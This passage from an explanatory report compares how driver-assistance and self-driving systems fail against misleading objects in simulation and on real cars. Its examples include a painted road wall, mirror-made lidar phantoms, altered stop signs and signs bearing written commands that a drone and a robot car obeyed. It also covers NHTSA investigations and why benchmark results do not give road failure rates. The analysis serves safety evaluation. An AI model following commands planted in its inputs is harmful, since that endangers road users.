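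The video is a demonstration, not a study. According to InsideEVs, viewers soon objected that Rober had used basic Autopilot instead of the more advanced FSD and had filmed several takes. They also pointed out that the other car came from Luminar, a lidar developer. Tesla Oracle, which defends Tesla, claims that Rober did not even use Autopilot properly. If these objections are right, the video is poor evidence about FSD, but it would still show that a car on public sale could fail to stop in time when driven at such a wall.

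Another YouTube creator, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD switched on. He first used a 2022 Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2. Over several passes, the car's screen barely registered the wall until it was a few feet away, according to TechEBlog's *Kyle Paul Tesla Cybertruck FSD Mark Rober Fake Wall*. Paul had to brake manually. He then used a Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and FSD version 13.2.8, which stopped on its own in both runs, MotorBiscuit reported.

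Tesla Oracle credits the newer software, but the two vehicles also had different computers, and Paul drove the Cybertruck in evening light. Less light on the wall could have made the painted road look less like the real one or made it harder to detect. Running both software versions on the same car at the same time of day would isolate the effect of the software. Two successful stops are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 78 percent.

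### Investigations and allegations from public roads

Several official investigations in the United States also concern Tesla's driver assistance. The reports on them described here include cases in which the car may have misread a signal or failed to detect a hazard, but none of these reports identifies a misleading object as the cause.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after receiving 58 reports of traffic violations. The reports included 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the software did not recognize traffic lights correctly, but a car could also have recognized the light and then planned badly. The number of complaints had risen to 62 by December, according to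 Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (2026).

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. In March 2026, the agency raised it to an engineering analysis, a more serious level that can lead to a recall. According to AP, it was examining nine crashes in which the cameras did not detect hazards and the software did not alert the driver quickly enough. Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of them. Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or contained requests for redaction.

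A third file, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), records that the agency began to evaluate a petition about Tesla's robotaxis on 9 October 2026. The petitioner alleges that the cars exceed posted speed limits in active school zones, and supplied three links to video footage as the main evidence. NHTSA lists no crashes and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. Even if the videos show speeding, they cannot show whether a car misread the sign, missed it or did not recognize that the lower limit was in force.

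### Failures in simulation and on real vehicles

The table compares the main failures in the simulated tests with what researchers, drivers and video creators found on real vehicles.

| Failure | In simulation | On real vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping for a pictured stop sign | Found in CARLA | Found in a Tesla Model X (2020) and Weedman's Model 3 (2021) |
| Braking for a false lidar object created by a mirror | Found with Autoware in CARLA | Found with Autoware on a research vehicle |
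| Driving at a picture of a road | Four Fail2Drive agents failed at every wall | A Model Y failed; a Cybertruck stopped twice |
| Missing a stop sign altered with a published pattern | No violations in the main LGSVL tests | 2 of 12 combinations hid the sign from the car's display |
| Following a written command on a sign | Found with a simulated drone | Found with a small robot car, not tested on a commercial car |

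The mirror tests are the closest match to the simulations because both used Autoware. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) had the software drive a real vehicle past mirrors, with a safety driver ready to intervene. The vehicle braked for objects that existed only in the reflected laser light, sometimes making a full emergency stop. Simulated and real tests therefore both show that lidar can cause phantom stops as well as prevent them.

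For altered stop signs, both the simulated drives and the tests on commercial cars suggest that the share of images in which a detector misses a sign greatly overstates how often the whole system misses it. However, the commercial tests covered only attacks that earlier work had shown to carry over to other detectors, and did not include SysAdv, which caused violations in simulation.

The wall tests are harder to compare, because the agents in *Fail2Drive* failed even with a brick wall. Lidar was neither necessary nor sufficient for stopping, since the Cybertruck stopped using only cameras and a CARLA agent with lidar crashed.

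Commercial cars also have features that many academic agents lack. Memory helps against hidden signs, and additional sensors help against projections. Maps are not why the altered signs failed on the parking roof, because no map would have included those temporary signs. Remote staff might shorten a phantom stop by helping a stranded robotaxi continue, but they could hardly prevent the first seconds of hard braking.

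With driver assistance, a person also remains in charge and can press the accelerator or, as Paul did, the brake. Researchers can add some of these protections to a simulated car. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated several safety mechanisms to test how well they limit the effect of attacks on a widely used driver-assistance system.

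The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) covers work in which researchers specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones on a real vehicle. A tester could do the same with two billboards, one blank and one showing a stop sign.

### Why a benchmark cannot give a failure rate on the road

As with failures found by search, a benchmark result does not show how often a failure would happen on the road. That also depends on exposure, which is how often the car meets such objects. For phantom stops, the expected number per million miles is

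*N* = Σₖ *λ*ₖ*p*ₖ

where *λ*ₖ is the number of encounters with objects of type *k* per million miles, and *p*ₖ is the chance of a phantom stop at each encounter. A benchmark can estimate *p*ₖ for the objects it contains, but not *λ*ₖ, because its designers decide how many of each type to include.

In an example with invented numbers, car A stops at 20 percent of billboards that show a stop sign, and car B stops at 2 percent.

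| Invented example | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a phantom stop at each billboard | 20% | 2% |
| Such billboards met per million miles | 1 | 50 |
| Phantom stops per million miles | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Car B is ten times better than the other car on a benchmark, but it makes five times as many phantom stops on the road because it drives in a region with far more of these billboards. If both cars drove in the same region, car B would again be ten times better. The benchmark can therefore rank the cars for this one object, but it does not give either car's rate of phantom stops on the road.

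An average also doesn't show that some drivers pass such objects more often than others. If car A stopped on 20 percent of passes, a commuter who drove it past the same billboard 500 times a year would have 100 phantom stops, while most other owners would have none. Weedman's car braked repeatedly at one billboard, as would be expected with a fixed object on a regular route. To estimate crashes, a tester would also need the chance that a following vehicle hits the stopped car, which varies with speed and traffic.

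Complaints to a regulator come from real roads, but they count only the failures that someone reported, usually without the number of miles driven or signs passed. The 62 complaints about FSD amount to about one for every 47,000 vehicles in the investigation. The school-zone file lists four reports for an estimated 1,000 robotaxis, or one for every 250. These rates differ by a factor of almost 190, but they can't be used to compare how often the vehicles misbehave. The complaints concern different behavior, a robotaxi may drive far more each day than a private car, and three of the four robotaxi reports are social media posts that the petitioner collected.

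A fleet would have to drive about 3 million miles without a phantom stop to show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one per million miles. Those miles would have to include a typical mix of roads and billboards, and if the software had a major update during the test, the earlier results might not apply to the new version.
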